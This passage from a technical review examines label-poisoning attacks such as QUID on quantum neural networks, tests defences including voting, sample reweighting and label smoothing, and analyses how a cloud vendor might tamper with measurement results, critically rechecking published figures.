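Research on classical machine learning supports these thresholds well. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls label errors "class-preserving" if they leave the most likely class unchanged at every point. Its counterexample is a dataset in which wolves are more likely to be labeled "dog" than "wolf". *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves that when classes don't overlap, the ideal classifier stays the same if and only if the true label remains the most common one. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves the (K − 1)/K limit for a family of training methods, provided that training converges to the ideal model.

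Oyen and colleagues also tested the thresholds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Even with a training method designed to cope with bad labels, accuracy fell from 83% to 22% as the share of wrong labels rose from 40% to 60%, when all the mislabelled images in a class got the same wrong label. When the errors were spread over five wrong labels, accuracy fell only from 87% to 82% over the same range.

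The evidence on QNNs is thinner. In *Superior resilience to poisoning and amenability to unlearning in quantum machine learning*, Chen and Zhang (2025) trained a simulated ten-qubit QNN on 500 images of 1s and 9s. Its accuracy on new images stayed high until about half the training labels were wrong, then collapsed, which they liken to a phase transition. A classical network got worse almost from the start because it memorised the wrong labels. With only two classes, though, the halfway point is bound to matter, because flipping 60% of the labels is the same as flipping 40% and swapping the names of the classes. The experiment also can't distinguish consistent wrong labels from random ones, because each class has only one possible wrong label. It does support the assumption that a QNN learns the common label and ignores the exceptions, at least in this set-up, but other work has found that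 QNNs can memorise pure noise.

Another of Kundu and Ghosh's results is consistent with the count. QUID did less damage on all four datasets when they also replaced the altered examples' features with random numbers than when they changed only the labels. Random features are mostly away from those of the real images, so the wrong labels attached to them don't directly conflict with the true ones.

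Kundu and Ghosh compare QUID only with random choices of label. Another control experiment would help to show whether the distances between quantum states matter. Researchers could give each class a fixed, arbitrary wrong label, so that 0s become 1s, 1s become 2s and so on, and compare the damage with QUID's at the same poison ratio. If the arbitrary labels did as much damage, the distances would matter little, and an attacker who could edit the labels wouldn't need to know the encoding circuit.

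### When one label takes over

If classes overlap, QUID can do serious damage at poison ratios well below 0.5. One class may be the furthest from nearly all the others, as C is from both A and B in the one-qubit example, and QUID then gives that class's label to poisoned samples from all of them.

The next example is also a calculation from assumptions, not a published result. A dataset has ten classes of equal size, one class, F, is furthest from the other nine, and the poison ratio is 0.3. F starts with 10% of the labels and keeps 7%. It gains 30% of the other 90%, which is 27%, and ends up with 34% of all labels. No other class has more than 10%. A model that can barely distinguish the classes would do best in training by always predicting F, which would get 10% of a balanced test set right.

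A model doesn't have to be that weak to suffer. Suppose that with correct labels it would have given the true class a probability p for some input, and F almost none. After the attack, the true label has a share of (1 − ε)p among similar inputs and F has a share of about ε. F wins if

$$p < \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.3 the limit is 0.43, so the model now predicts F for every input where it would have given the true class a probability below 0.43. Evenly spread errors can't do this below the (K − 1)/K threshold, because they shrink the gaps between the classes but keep the classes in the same order. Zhu and colleagues prove that only this pattern of errors is safe no matter how much the classes overlap.

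Nowmi and colleagues' results only partly fit this calculation. Without noise, their angle-encoded models classified 42% to 56% of ten-digit MNIST images correctly when trained on correct labels. At a poison ratio of 0.3, QUID reduced their accuracy to about 10%, the score of a model that always gives the same answer. But a 50-layer amplitude-encoded model fell from 84% to about 19%, a steeper drop than the calculation predicts for a model that accurate. Counting the labels these models predicted would show whether they assigned most images to one class.

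### Density matrices on real hardware

The main limitation Kundu and Ghosh acknowledge is that QUID needs density matrices. On real hardware, the attacker would have to reconstruct them through quantum state tomography, which means preparing the same state many times and measuring it in different ways.

The number of measurements needed to estimate a density matrix grows exponentially with the number of qubits. The density matrix of n qubits contains 4ⁿ − 1 independent numbers, which is 255 for four qubits, 65,535 for eight and about a trillion for twenty. One standard method measures each qubit along one of three axes, in all 3ⁿ combinations. At 1,000 shots per combination, a single data point takes 81,000 shots on four qubits and 6.6 million on eight. Kundu and Ghosh argue that classical models can now approximate density matrices accurately, so the attack may remain practical for larger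 QNNs. Measuring only a few averages would take fewer shots, but they say it loses too much information.

In many cases the attacker could avoid the problem altogether, because they already have the features and the encoding circuit. With one R_Y rotation per qubit and no entangling gates, the distance between the noiseless states for two data points x and y is

$$d = \sqrt{2 - 2\prod_{i=1}^{n}\cos^2\frac{x_i-y_i}{2}}\,,$$

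and a laptop can compute this as easily for 100 qubits as for four. Amplitude encoding has an equally simple formula. Tomography matters more if the encoding entangles the qubits in a way that ordinary computers can't simulate, or if the attacker wants the distances to include the machine's own noise.

Even then, measured distances might be of little use with many qubits, because the distances cluster near √2. If two data points have 20 features that each differ by 60°, the formula gives a distance of 1.412, and if each differs by 90°, it gives 1.414. A reconstruction from a limited number of noisy shots probably couldn't tell which distance is larger, although an exact calculation can.

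## How much accuracy is lost, and do defences restore it?

In simulations of noisy quantum computers, a QNN can misclassify more than 90% of inputs after a QUID attack relabels half of its training examples. When the attack relabels a tenth, small four-class models usually lose only a few percentage points of accuracy. Between those levels, results vary between studies, partly because the studies use different data and measure the damage differently. The defences tested so far recover some accuracy when a moderate share of examples is relabelled, but very little when the share is high.

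### Four classes and 700 training images

Kundu and Ghosh trained most of their models on 700 images from four classes and tested them on 300 others. The QNN encoded each image's eight features on four qubits, two per qubit, and trained for 30 epochs. Random guessing would classify about 25% of the test images correctly. All the experiments ran on a simulator, including the tests labelled with the names of IBM machines.

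Without noise, a model trained on correct MNIST-4 labels classified 94.3% of the test images correctly. At a poison ratio of 0.5, randomly flipping labels lowered this only to 91.6%, while QUID lowered it to 43.9%. On the other three datasets, QUID lowered accuracy from between 81.3% and 88.9% to between 30.0% and 37.0%.

Kundu and Ghosh then added noise models of two IBM quantum computers. With the IBM Brisbane noise model, accuracy on MNIST-4 was 83.1% with correct labels, 71.7% with random flips and 10.3% with QUID. With the IBM Kyiv noise model, accuracy with QUID was 8.9%.

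Their most complete series varies the poison ratio. It uses the simplest of three parameterised circuits and a 5% error probability after every gate.

| Dataset | No attack | QUID, ε = 0.1 | QUID, ε = 0.3 | QUID, ε = 0.5 | QUID, ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-4 | 93.3% | 92.6% | 82.3% | 31.6% | 0.99% |
| Fashion-4 | 87.0% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 7.9% | 0.66% |
| Kuzushiji-4 | 77.6% | 27.3% | 70.6% | 27.3% | 0.66% |
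| Letters-4 | 84.3% | 81.6% | 61.3% | 12.6% | 1.99% |

At a poison ratio of 0.7, the MNIST-4 model classified about three of the 300 test images correctly, while random guessing would get about 75 right. The model must have learned to distinguish the classes but assigned them the wrong labels, as expected when most training images in a class share the same wrong label. With random label flips at the same ratio, accuracy was 53.3%. This is also expected, because when errors are spread evenly across the other three classes, the true label remains the most common until the ratio reaches 0.75.

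At a poison ratio of 0.1, accuracy falls by 0.7 points on MNIST-4, 2.7 on Letters-4 and 4.1 on Fashion-4. On Kuzushiji-4, the published accuracy at 0.1 is 27.3%, about 50 points below the clean model, but it rises to 70.6% at 0.3 and returns to exactly 27.3% at 0.5. Tripling the number of wrong labels shouldn't improve a model by 43 points, and Kundu and Ghosh write that ratios up to 0.1 do little harm. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the figure for 0.5 into the wrong cell. Training could also have failed and produced a model that gives every image the same label, in which case its accuracy would equal that class's share of the test set. The 27.3% figure is therefore poor evidence that relabelling a tenth of the data is enough to cause a large loss of accuracy.

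The more complicated circuits suffered more from the noise itself. On MNIST-4, the most complicated one scored 72.6% with correct labels, 54.3% with random flips at a ratio of 0.1, and 46.9% with QUID at the same ratio, so most of the loss has little to do with QUID's choice of labels. It scored 20.9% at both 0.5 and 0.7, and never fell as low as the simplest circuit. Kundu and Ghosh attribute this to noise eventually randomising the outputs.

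Another test used an eight-qubit model on all ten MNIST digits, with 2,000 images in total. At a ratio of 0.5, QUID lowered accuracy by about 41 points more than random flips did.

The tables give a single figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. With 300 test images, the random choice of images alone produces a standard error of 1.7 percentage points at 90% accuracy and 2.9 at 50%. Differences of a point or two could therefore be due to chance, but a fall from 94% to 44% is far too large for that.

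### Ten and 23 classes

The re-test by Nowmi and colleagues used harder tasks. Their QNNs had to recognise the ten MNIST digits and sort Android malware into the 23 classes of the AZ-Class dataset. The team trained them on 700 examples per class, tested them on 2,000 examples, and averaged three runs. They report relative accuracy, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without the attack.

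Without noise, their angle-encoded models had these relative accuracies, depending on the number of layers:

| Poison ratio | MNIST, ten classes | AZ-Class, 23 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.11 |

At a poison ratio of 0.3, the ten-digit models kept about a fifth of their accuracy, while the noiseless models in Kundu and Ghosh's original experiments kept between 81% and 97%. The clean ten-digit models were weak, so a fifth of their accuracy is no better than guessing, and accuracy in the MNIST column barely changes between poison ratios of 0.3 and 0.5.

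Neither study isolates the reason for the difference, and the two also differ in learning rate, stopping rule and image compression. Still, the number of classes and the weakness of the clean models are the most likely reasons, because when a model barely separates its classes, a single label can take over at a poison ratio well below 0.5. Relabelling 30% of the data was nearly harmless on MNIST-4, where accuracy stayed at 91.0% without noise, but did severe damage on ten digits, so no single poison ratio marks the start of serious damage for every QNN.

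The re-test did reproduce the original finding that QUID's labels do much more harm than random ones. When Nowmi and colleagues flipped half the labels at random, a two-layer, angle-encoded model kept 93% of its accuracy on MNIST, compared with 22% under QUID. The random-flip models trained on the full MNIST dataset and the QUID models on a subset, but that difference is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

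### Does noise strengthen the attack or weaken it?

Kundu and Ghosh conclude that QUID does more damage on noisy machines. At a poison ratio of 0.5, adding noise lowered the poisoned model's accuracy from 43.9% to 31.6% on MNIST-4 and from 31.9% to 7.9% on Fashion-4. Nowmi and colleagues, by contrast, describe noise as a natural defence for amplitude-encoded models and find that it changes little for angle-encoded ones at that ratio.

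Amplitude encoding appears to offer protection only because its accuracy under attack is reported relative to the clean model's accuracy. Multiplying the two gives the actual accuracy under attack, as the table shows for amplitude encoding on MNIST at a poison ratio of 0.5.

| Layers | Clean, no noise | QUID, no noise | Ratio | Clean, with noise | QUID, with noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
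| 2 | 45.5% | 11.8% | 0.26 | 18.1% | 14.1% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 60.8% | 11.6% | 0.19 | 16.4% | 11.6% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 84.3% | 15.2% | 0.18 | 15.5% | 9.8% | 0.63 |

The ratios rise steeply with noise because noise destroys most of the clean model's accuracy, leaving little for the attack to remove. The poisoned models are about as inaccurate with noise as without it. On AZ-Class, their accuracy even fell slightly when noise was present, from between 5% and 7% to about 4%.

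In Nowmi and colleagues' table, noise raises the attack success rate, their second measure, for amplitude encoding in four of the six cases at a ratio of 0.5, although they write that noise slightly lowers it.

With angle encoding, the clean models survive the noise better, so the comparison is more informative. At a ratio of 0.5, the poisoned models are already close to guessing, so noise can't lower their accuracy much. At 0.1, where accuracy had further to fall, noise lowered the relative accuracy in five of six cases. The largest drop was in the two-layer MNIST model, from 0.69 to 0.49. These results are in the same direction as Kundu and Ghosh's, which also come from angle encoding.

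Kundu and Ghosh's comparison, however, used different training methods for the noiseless and noisy models. The noiseless models trained with exact gradients, which a simulator can calculate, while the noisy models trained with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random steps. Part of the extra damage to the noisy models may come from this cruder method. The comparison is also harder to interpret at a ratio of 0.5, because consistent wrong labels and true labels are then about equally common, and a small disturbance can decide which of them the model learns.

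The figures for a ratio of 0.3 avoid the second problem. At that ratio, QUID lowered accuracy on MNIST-4 by 3.3 points without noise and 11.0 with it, and on Letters-4 by 16.9 and 23.0. On Fashion-4 and Kuzushiji-4, the losses with and without noise were within a point of each other. Noise therefore made the attack more damaging on two datasets and made no real difference on the other two, a weaker result than the one at 0.5 suggests.

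The studies also apply noise at different strengths and, it seems, at different times. Kundu and Ghosh mostly use a 5% error probability and keep the noise on during training, so the model can adapt to it. Nowmi and colleagues use 1%, train their baseline models without noise and add it for testing. Adding noise only for testing could hurt a poisoned hybrid model, because noise shrinks the measured averages but doesn't change the constants in the classical layer. If QUID has made one label very common in the training data, that label's constant is probably large, and shrinking the averages would push more predictions towards that label. Neither group tested this explanation.

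### Are QNNs better than classical networks at ignoring random flips?

Flipping labels at random requires no knowledge of the encoding, and QNNs seem to tolerate it well. Nowmi and colleagues randomly flipped half the labels and trained both QNNs and a classical network. Without noise, the QNNs kept between 79% and slightly more than 100% of their clean accuracy, while the classical network kept about 50%. Chen and Zhang saw a similar advantage in two-class experiments and call this resilience intrinsic to quantum models.

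Nowmi and colleagues are more sceptical about their own result. They give two reasons why it may say little about quantum computing:

- The classical network started at about 96%, so it had further to fall than QNNs that started at 50% or 66%.
- The QNNs received compressed inputs, just nine numbers per example with angle encoding, and this discards much of the detail that a model could use to memorise individual wrong labels.

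Both points are reasonable for the angle-encoded models but not for the 50-layer amplitude-encoded model. Trained on correct labels, that model classified 92.6% of the MNIST test images correctly, using 512 numbers per image instead of the original 784 pixels. With half the labels flipped, it kept 97% of that accuracy, scoring about 90%, while the classical network fell from 96.6% to about 48%. A four-point difference in starting accuracy can't explain a final gap of about 40 points, and the 512 numbers should keep nearly all the useful detail.

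The objection about inputs does not apply to Chen and Zhang's experiment, because both models received the same data. But the models differed greatly in size. For the digits, the classical network had roughly 16,500 adjustable weights, while the QNN had fewer than 250 adjustable angles. The classical network was large enough to memorise each of the 500 training images.

Chen and Zhang checked whether network size mattered, using a second dataset of simulated quantum states from a chain of 12 spins. They shrank the classical network's hidden layers to eight and two units, and its accuracy still declined steadily as they flipped more labels. But that network takes 8,192 numbers as input, so even the smallest version had about 65,000 weights for 197 training examples. The check shows that the pattern holds across some change in size, but it doesn't compare networks of similar size.

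*Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (Epa, Epa and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between two medical image classifiers that differed in only one part. Both used the same large pretrained vision network, whose weights stayed fixed, and compressed its output to eight numbers. One passed these numbers through a simulated eight-qubit circuit and the other through an ordinary neural-network layer. They had 6,369 and 6,449 adjustable parameters. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, both scored 90.9% when trained with correct labels. The table shows their accuracy with half the training labels randomly flipped.

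| Dataset | With the quantum circuit | With the classical layer |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 89.75% | 78.96% |
| OCTMNIST | 57.97% | 49.80% |
| OrganAMNIST | 82.34% | 75.33% |
| OrganCMNIST | 74.85% | 71.57% |
| BloodMNIST | 80.03% | 77.43% |
| DermaMNIST | 69.31% | 69.34% |

The quantum circuit helped on five of the six datasets, by 2.6 to 10.8 points. So some advantage remains when size and inputs match, though it varies a lot between datasets and is much smaller than the 40-point gap in the other study.

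Epa and colleagues explain it by smoothness. Each of the eight numbers enters their circuit once, as a single rotation angle, and this limits how quickly any measured average can change:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right| \le 1,$$

where f is a measured average and z_j is one of the inputs. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to give different answers to two nearly identical images, and a function that changes slowly finds this hard. The classical layer has no such limit, because training can make its weights as large as it likes.

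The circuit can still memorise, as it reproduced 36.1% of the labels when Epa and colleagues trained it on completely random ones, close to the classical layer's 39.1%. The two differed more after long training. By epoch 60, the quantum version's test accuracy had fallen 2.5 points since its best epoch, while the classical version's had fallen 6.5 points.

They don't claim that the advantage requires quantum mechanics. A classical layer with the same limit on its slope might do just as well, and they call testing this the obvious next experiment. They also predict that the advantage would shrink if the circuit encoded its inputs repeatedly, as some QNNs do.

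Chen and Zhang offer a related explanation based on the curvature of the loss. Wrong labels made the curvature of their classical network about a hundred times larger, a sign that the model had bent itself around individual examples, and left the QNN's almost unchanged. They derive the effect for a one-qubit classifier with output z = cos(πx + θ). Its curvature with respect to θ is

$$p(1-p)\sin^2(\pi x+\theta) \;-\; (p-y)\cos(\pi x+\theta),$$

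where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1. The second term can be negative for a mislabelled example, which offsets some of the curvature that other examples add. For a single classical neuron, the corresponding expression is never negative. But an ordinary computer can calculate a cosine perfectly well, so a classical model with this formula would behave identically. Like Epa and colleagues' result, the derivation supports a claim about smooth, periodic functions more than one about quantum hardware.

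None of this gives a customer much protection against QUID, because a model that ignores scattered errors can still learn a wrong label if it becomes the most common one. Both QUID studies tested the attack only on QNNs, so how QUID's labels would affect a classical network is an open question.

### An intrusion detector with 170 wrong labels

An attacker who wants to cause only one type of mistake may need far fewer changes. Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026), in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a four-qubit QNN to distinguish normal network traffic from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests. They then relabelled some of the attack traffic as harmless. They assumed the attacker was a data supplier who knew nothing about the model.

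The 2,000 labelled examples included 1,134 attacks. Relabelling 5% or 10% of the attacks (56 or 113 examples) had no measurable effect, and the selected model still caught every attack in the test set. When 15% (170 examples) were relabelled, the selected model missed 38.7% of the attacks in the test set. The attacker did not change the labels of normal traffic, so those 170 are 8.5% of all the labels.

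The number of relabelled attacks doesn't explain such a sudden change. With 15% of attacks relabelled, an ideal model would change its answer only for traffic that originally had a 50% to 59% chance of being an attack, and it's hard to believe that 38.7% of the attacks fell in that narrow range.

The training process is a more likely cause. Even with correct labels, training from different random starting points produced models with either about 92% or about 75% accuracy. The reported average suggests that two of the five clean runs ended at the lower level. With 15% of labels wrong, all five runs ended near 76%. If each run had a 40% chance of ending there anyway, all five would do so about 1% of the time, so the wrong labels probably mattered. They may have made training more likely to settle on a poor solution that it could also reach with correct labels. Still, five runs on one dataset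 are weak evidence for a threshold between 10% and 15%.

Ajmal and colleagues also ran a poisoned model on a real quantum computer, IBM Fez, after training it in simulation with 10% of the attack labels changed. It classified 92% of 50 test samples correctly, the same as the clean model on that machine. This level of poisoning had done no harm in simulation either, so the run doesn't show what happens to a badly damaged model on hardware.

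### SS-DPA: voting between models

Kundu and Ghosh tested one defence against QUID, SS-DPA, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021. SS-DPA divides the labels into k groups and trains one model per group. Each model sees only its own group's labels but the features of the whole training set. The models then vote on every new input. A wrong label can influence only one model, and therefore one vote, so a few flipped labels can't overturn a class with a clear lead.

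Voting among models trained on separate groups of data works best with many groups and few flipped labels. Kundu and Ghosh used three groups because their datasets were small. Even a unanimous vote of three is only guaranteed to survive one flipped label, and QUID changes 210 of the 700 labels at a poison ratio of 0.3. If the changed labels are spread evenly, each model trains on about 233 labels, of which 70 are wrong, so the poison ratio is still 0.3.

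| Dataset | ε = 0.3, undefended | ε = 0.3, SS-DPA | ε = 0.5, undefended | ε = 0.5, SS-DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-4 | 91.0% | 91.3% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Fashion-4 | 75.0% | 75.3% | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Kuzushiji-4 | 73.7% | 80.3% | 37.0% | 40.7% |
| Letters-4 | 72.0% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 21.0% |

The best result was on Kuzushiji-4 at a ratio of 0.3, where SS-DPA recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost from the clean level of 81.3%. On MNIST-4 and Fashion-4 at the same ratio, accuracy rose by 0.3 points, equivalent to one test image. At a ratio of 0.5, every defended model was still at least 40 points below its clean accuracy.

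On Letters-4, the defence lowered accuracy from 30.0% to 21.0%. Voting helps if the individual models are usually right, but it can amplify their errors if they agree on a wrong answer. That may have happened here, but the Fashion-4 model started almost as low and gained nine points, so random variation between training runs could also explain the drop. SS-DPA is also expensive because the customer has to train several QNNs to get one classifier.

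### Q-Detection: giving suspicious examples less weight

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Detection*, try to find the poisoned examples and leave them out. Their method rests on the idea that a model trained mostly on good data will have a high loss on examples with wrong labels. A small second network looks at the loss L_i of each example and gives it a weight w_i between 0 and 1. The two networks then take turns:

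$$\min_\theta \sum_i w_i L_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\psi \sum_i (1-w_i)L_i,$$

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and ψ for those of the weighting network. In the first step the classifier learns mainly from the examples with high weights. In the second, the weighting network adjusts itself so that the examples with low weights are the ones with high losses. After enough rounds, the low weights should mark the poisoned examples.

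The "Q" refers to how the second network trains. He and colleagues turn its training into an optimisation problem that suits a quantum annealer, a type of quantum computer that searches for low-energy states. They mainly used simulators of such machines. They protected a classical model that recognises German traffic signs, so their paper doesn't test the method on a QNN.

In that setting, with up to 30% of the labels flipped, its larger versions picked 4,000 training images without including a single poisoned one. A version whose weighting network had only 20 units selected about nine times as much poisoned data as a random choice would contain. Meta-Sift, a purely classical method, did as well as the larger versions on this measure.

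Nowmi and colleagues adapted the method to QNNs under attack by QUID, with an ordinary computer in place of the annealer. Angle-encoded models at a ratio of 0.3 benefited most:

| Dataset and layers | ε = 0.3, undefended | ε = 0.3, Q-Detection | ε = 0.5, undefended | ε = 0.5, Q-Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| MNIST, 5 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
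| AZ-Class, 2 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| AZ-Class, 5 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AZ-Class, 10 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

These are relative accuracies without noise. The largest gain, on the ten-layer MNIST model, is from about 11% to about 26% actual accuracy, compared with 56% for the clean model. That is a real improvement, but it recovers only about a third of the lost accuracy.

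At a poisoning ratio of 0.5, Q-Detection had no effect on MNIST. This makes sense because once wrong labels are as common as right ones, the correctly labelled examples can have the high losses, and the weighting network has no basis for favouring either group. At a ratio of 0.1, all three angle-encoded MNIST models did slightly worse with Q-Detection than without it, perhaps because it gave low weights to difficult but correctly labelled examples.

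### Softening or correcting the labels

Label smoothing is much cheaper. Normally the training target for an image labelled 7 is a probability of 1 for the 7 and 0 for everything else. Smoothing moves a fraction α of the probability to all K classes equally:

$$\tilde y_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With ten classes and α = 0.2, the value Nowmi and colleagues used, the target becomes 0.82 for the 7 and 0.02 for each other digit. Training then rewards extreme confidence less, so the model is under less pressure to memorise a stray wrong label.

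The paper evaluates smoothing against random flips of half the labels, but not against QUID. Smoothing raised the classical network's relative accuracy from 0.51 to 0.59 on one dataset and from 0.50 to 0.51 on the other. (The larger gain is attributed to MNIST in the text but to AZ-Class in the table.) The QNNs did not improve meaningfully, and some lost a lot of accuracy when noise was present. For example, a five-layer, angle-encoded model on MNIST fell from 1.00 to 0.63. Smoothing leaves the class scores closer together, which may make it easier for noise to change which one is highest.

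There is little reason to expect better results against QUID. Smoothing treats correct and incorrect labels the same way, so if a wrong label is the most common one for some kind of image, it remains the most common afterwards.

*SLT* (Zhuang, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that estimates how often examples of one class carry the label of another, and keeps these probabilities in a table. If the table indicates that 30% of 7s are labelled 1, training allows for that share of wrong labels and doesn't push the model to classify those 7s as 1s. The method updates the table whenever the model's predictions become more confident than at any earlier point in training.

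The defence was tested on simulated eight-qubit QNNs with small medical datasets and scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On chest X-rays with 50% label noise, it raised F1 from 60.8 to 83.9 when the wrong labels were random, but only from 45.3 to 47.4 when all mislabelled images from a class had the same wrong label.

The X-ray dataset has only two classes, healthy and pneumonia, so a random wrong label and a fixed wrong label are the same. The comparison therefore does not directly show that consistent wrong labels are harder to correct. If exactly half of the labels in each class were wrong, they would contain no information about the true diagnosis, and no correction could reach 83.9. The random version must have left more than half of the labels correct, perhaps because some of the random replacements happened to be the true label.

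The eye-scan dataset, RetinaMNIST, has five classes and allows a proper comparison. The method raised F1 on it from 22.7 to 25.6 with random wrong labels and from 23.4 to 28.4 with fixed ones, so it worked at least as well on fixed errors as on random ones. However, the scores were low throughout, and QUID's labels depend on both an image's class and its features, so a table of class-to-class probabilities can capture them only roughly.

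## Can training be corrupted while the data stays intact?

Even when the labels stay on the customer's own computers, the customer sends every circuit to the provider and gets every measurement result from it. Rahman, Haghparast and Mikkonen (2026), in *An End-to-End Threat Model for the Quantum-as-a-Service Pipeline*, divide this traffic into six stages, from the developer's computer to the repeated training loop. They list a way to tamper at each stage, and none of these involves the training data.

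An attacker can falsify the results, alter the circuit or run it on worse hardware. The harm depends largely on whether the tampering stays the same throughout training. Training can adapt to many changes that last from start to finish, but it adapts poorly to changes that come and go.

### Flipped measurement results

*Trustworthy and reliable computing using untrusted and unreliable quantum hardware* (Upadhyay and Ghosh, 2024) considers a low-cost vendor who flips some of the measured bits before returning them. The tampering coefficient t is the probability of a flip. Random tampering affects all the qubits or a random selection of them. In targeted tampering, the vendor first uses the untampered results to find the qubit that separates the right answer from the runner-up. If these are 100 and 101, flipping the last bit turns one into the other.

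The main example is a three-qubit circuit whose correct output is 111. When simulated for 10,000 shots with the noise of an IBM machine, the circuit produced 111 less often as t rose, and at t = 0.5 its most common output was the wrong answer 100.

That result is closer to a tie than it sounds. On a perfect machine with one tampered qubit, the right answer has probability 1 − t, and the answer that differs only in that qubit's bit has probability t. At t = 0.5 the two are equally likely, and the tampered bit carries no information. On real hardware, which one comes first probably depends on the tendency of qubits to decay from 1 to 0, which favours answers with more 0s. To make the wrong answer clearly more likely, a vendor would have to flip the bit more than half the time.

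A smaller coefficient, t = 0.1, also reduced the ratio between the right answer and the most common wrong one, by about 65% on average across the test circuits. For circuits with many qubits, this could change the answer. Upadhyay and Ghosh also ran the three-qubit circuit on a real IBM machine, but they had to model the flips because customers can't interfere with its readout.

They argue that a vendor could hide the flips among ordinary readout errors. For a five-qubit machine, they divide t by five before combining it with the readout error of the tampered qubit. A coefficient of 0.1 then gives a total error of only 2.8%, which is similar to that of other IBM qubits. But a customer who tested that one qubit would see much more. If the qubit normally misreads 2% of the time and the vendor then flips 10% of its results, it returns the wrong bit in

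$$0.02\times 0.9 + 0.98\times 0.1 = 11.6\%$$

of shots. To avoid this, the vendor would have to recognise test circuits and leave their results alone.

### Losses in an optimisation algorithm

The same two researchers, Upadhyay and Ghosh, had already applied such flips to a training loop in *Robust and Secure Hybrid Quantum-Classical Computation on Untrusted Cloud-Based Quantum Hardware* (2022), which studied the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA). QAOA looks for a good solution to a single problem and, unlike a QNN, has no training data. The problem was MaxCut, which means splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. The score, called the approximation ratio, is the average result divided by the best possible one.

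The circuit had two adjustable angles and ran for 50 iterations of 50 shots each on a simulated noisy machine. Flipping the bits of one randomly chosen qubit lowered the score by 8% on average at t = 0.1, and by 25% at t = 0.5, with a maximum of 30%. Changing the angles before the circuit ran lowered the score more, by up to about 40% when the vendor altered them by 90%.

In the published table, a loss that large occurs only on the smallest graph, which has two nodes and one connection. The score there fell from 0.84 to 0.50. A random split would cut a single connection half the time, so the 40% loss left the algorithm doing no better than guessing.

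Upadhyay and Ghosh also estimate that a customer would need at least 20 times as many iterations to match the result from an honest vendor. This estimate is much weaker than the measured losses because they extrapolated it from the curve for one four-node graph, with the vendor altering the angles by 50% during the first 30 iterations. They call this minimal tampering in the abstract, which is hard to accept when it covers more than half of a 50-iteration run.

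An optimiser can compensate for a constant error in the angles. If a vendor always multiplied an angle by 1.5, the optimiser could settle on two thirds of the right value and the circuit would work perfectly. The tampering may have done damage because the error varied, since the formula in the paper allows it to be positive or negative. Fifty iterations may also have been too few for the optimiser to adapt, and any adaptation became an error itself when the tampering stopped. After tampering in only the first few iterations, the score recovered to about 97% of the value reached without tampering. After tampering in 30 or more, it didn't recover within the run.

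A QNN's optimiser also relies on averages from the quantum computer, so false averages can push it in the wrong direction or slow it down. But percentages such as the 40% fall in the approximation ratio aren't estimates of how much accuracy a classifier would lose, because a QNN usually has many more than two angles, its classical layer can rescale what it receives, and a prediction is correct as long as the right class has the highest score.

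### How flips weaken a QNN's gradients

For a QNN, the effect of a constant flip is simple to calculate. Suppose a qubit gives 0 with probability p, so that its Pauli-Z average ⟨Z⟩ is 2p − 1. If someone flips each bit with probability t, a reported 0 is either a real 0 left alone or a flipped 1:

$$p' = (1-t)\,p + t\,(1-p).$$

The reported average is then

$$\langle Z\rangle' = 2p'-1 = (1-2t)(2p-1) = (1-2t)\langle Z\rangle.$$

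*Measurement Error Mitigation in Quantum Computers Through Classical Bit-Flip Correction* (2020) gives the same factor for ordinary readout errors. The factor is (1 − 2t)^Q for a joint measurement of Q qubits. At t = 0.25, a four-qubit measurement keeps a sixteenth of its value.

The parameter-shift rule computes each slope by subtracting one average from another, so if both shrink by the same factor, the slope does too. At t = 0.25, averages of 0.31, −0.62, 0.08 and 0.55 come back as about 0.16, −0.31, 0.04 and 0.28, and their slopes halve. The slope of the loss only roughly halves, because it also depends on the averages.

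A weaker signal doesn't reduce the shot error, which falls only with the square root of the number of shots, as *Estimating shots and variance on noisy quantum circuits* (2025) also illustrates with a single-qubit circuit. The customer therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2t)² times as many shots to measure a weakened slope as clearly as before.

| Flip probability t | What remains of each average | Shots needed, compared with no flips |
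|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 0.10 | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 0.25 | 50% | 4 times |
| 0.40 | 20% | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 10% | 100 times |
| 0.50 | nothing | no number is enough |

One training step with 24 angles and a batch of 32 data points takes 1,568 circuits. At 1,000 shots per circuit, the step needs about 1.6 million shots, or 6.3 million at t = 0.25. A provider that charges by the shot would also earn more from the increase. A customer who doesn't add shots gets smaller and less reliable steps. Doubling the learning rate would restore the steps' size but also double their random error.

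### What training can absorb

If t stays constant and below 0.5, training can still find a good model. The classical layer multiplies each average by a weight, so if the averages are halved, training can double the weights to compensate. *Effects of Quantum Noise on Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2019) similarly reports that constant noise, including bit flips, made the differences between good and bad angles smaller but left the best angles nearly unchanged. The paper extends this conclusion to other circuits with several layers.

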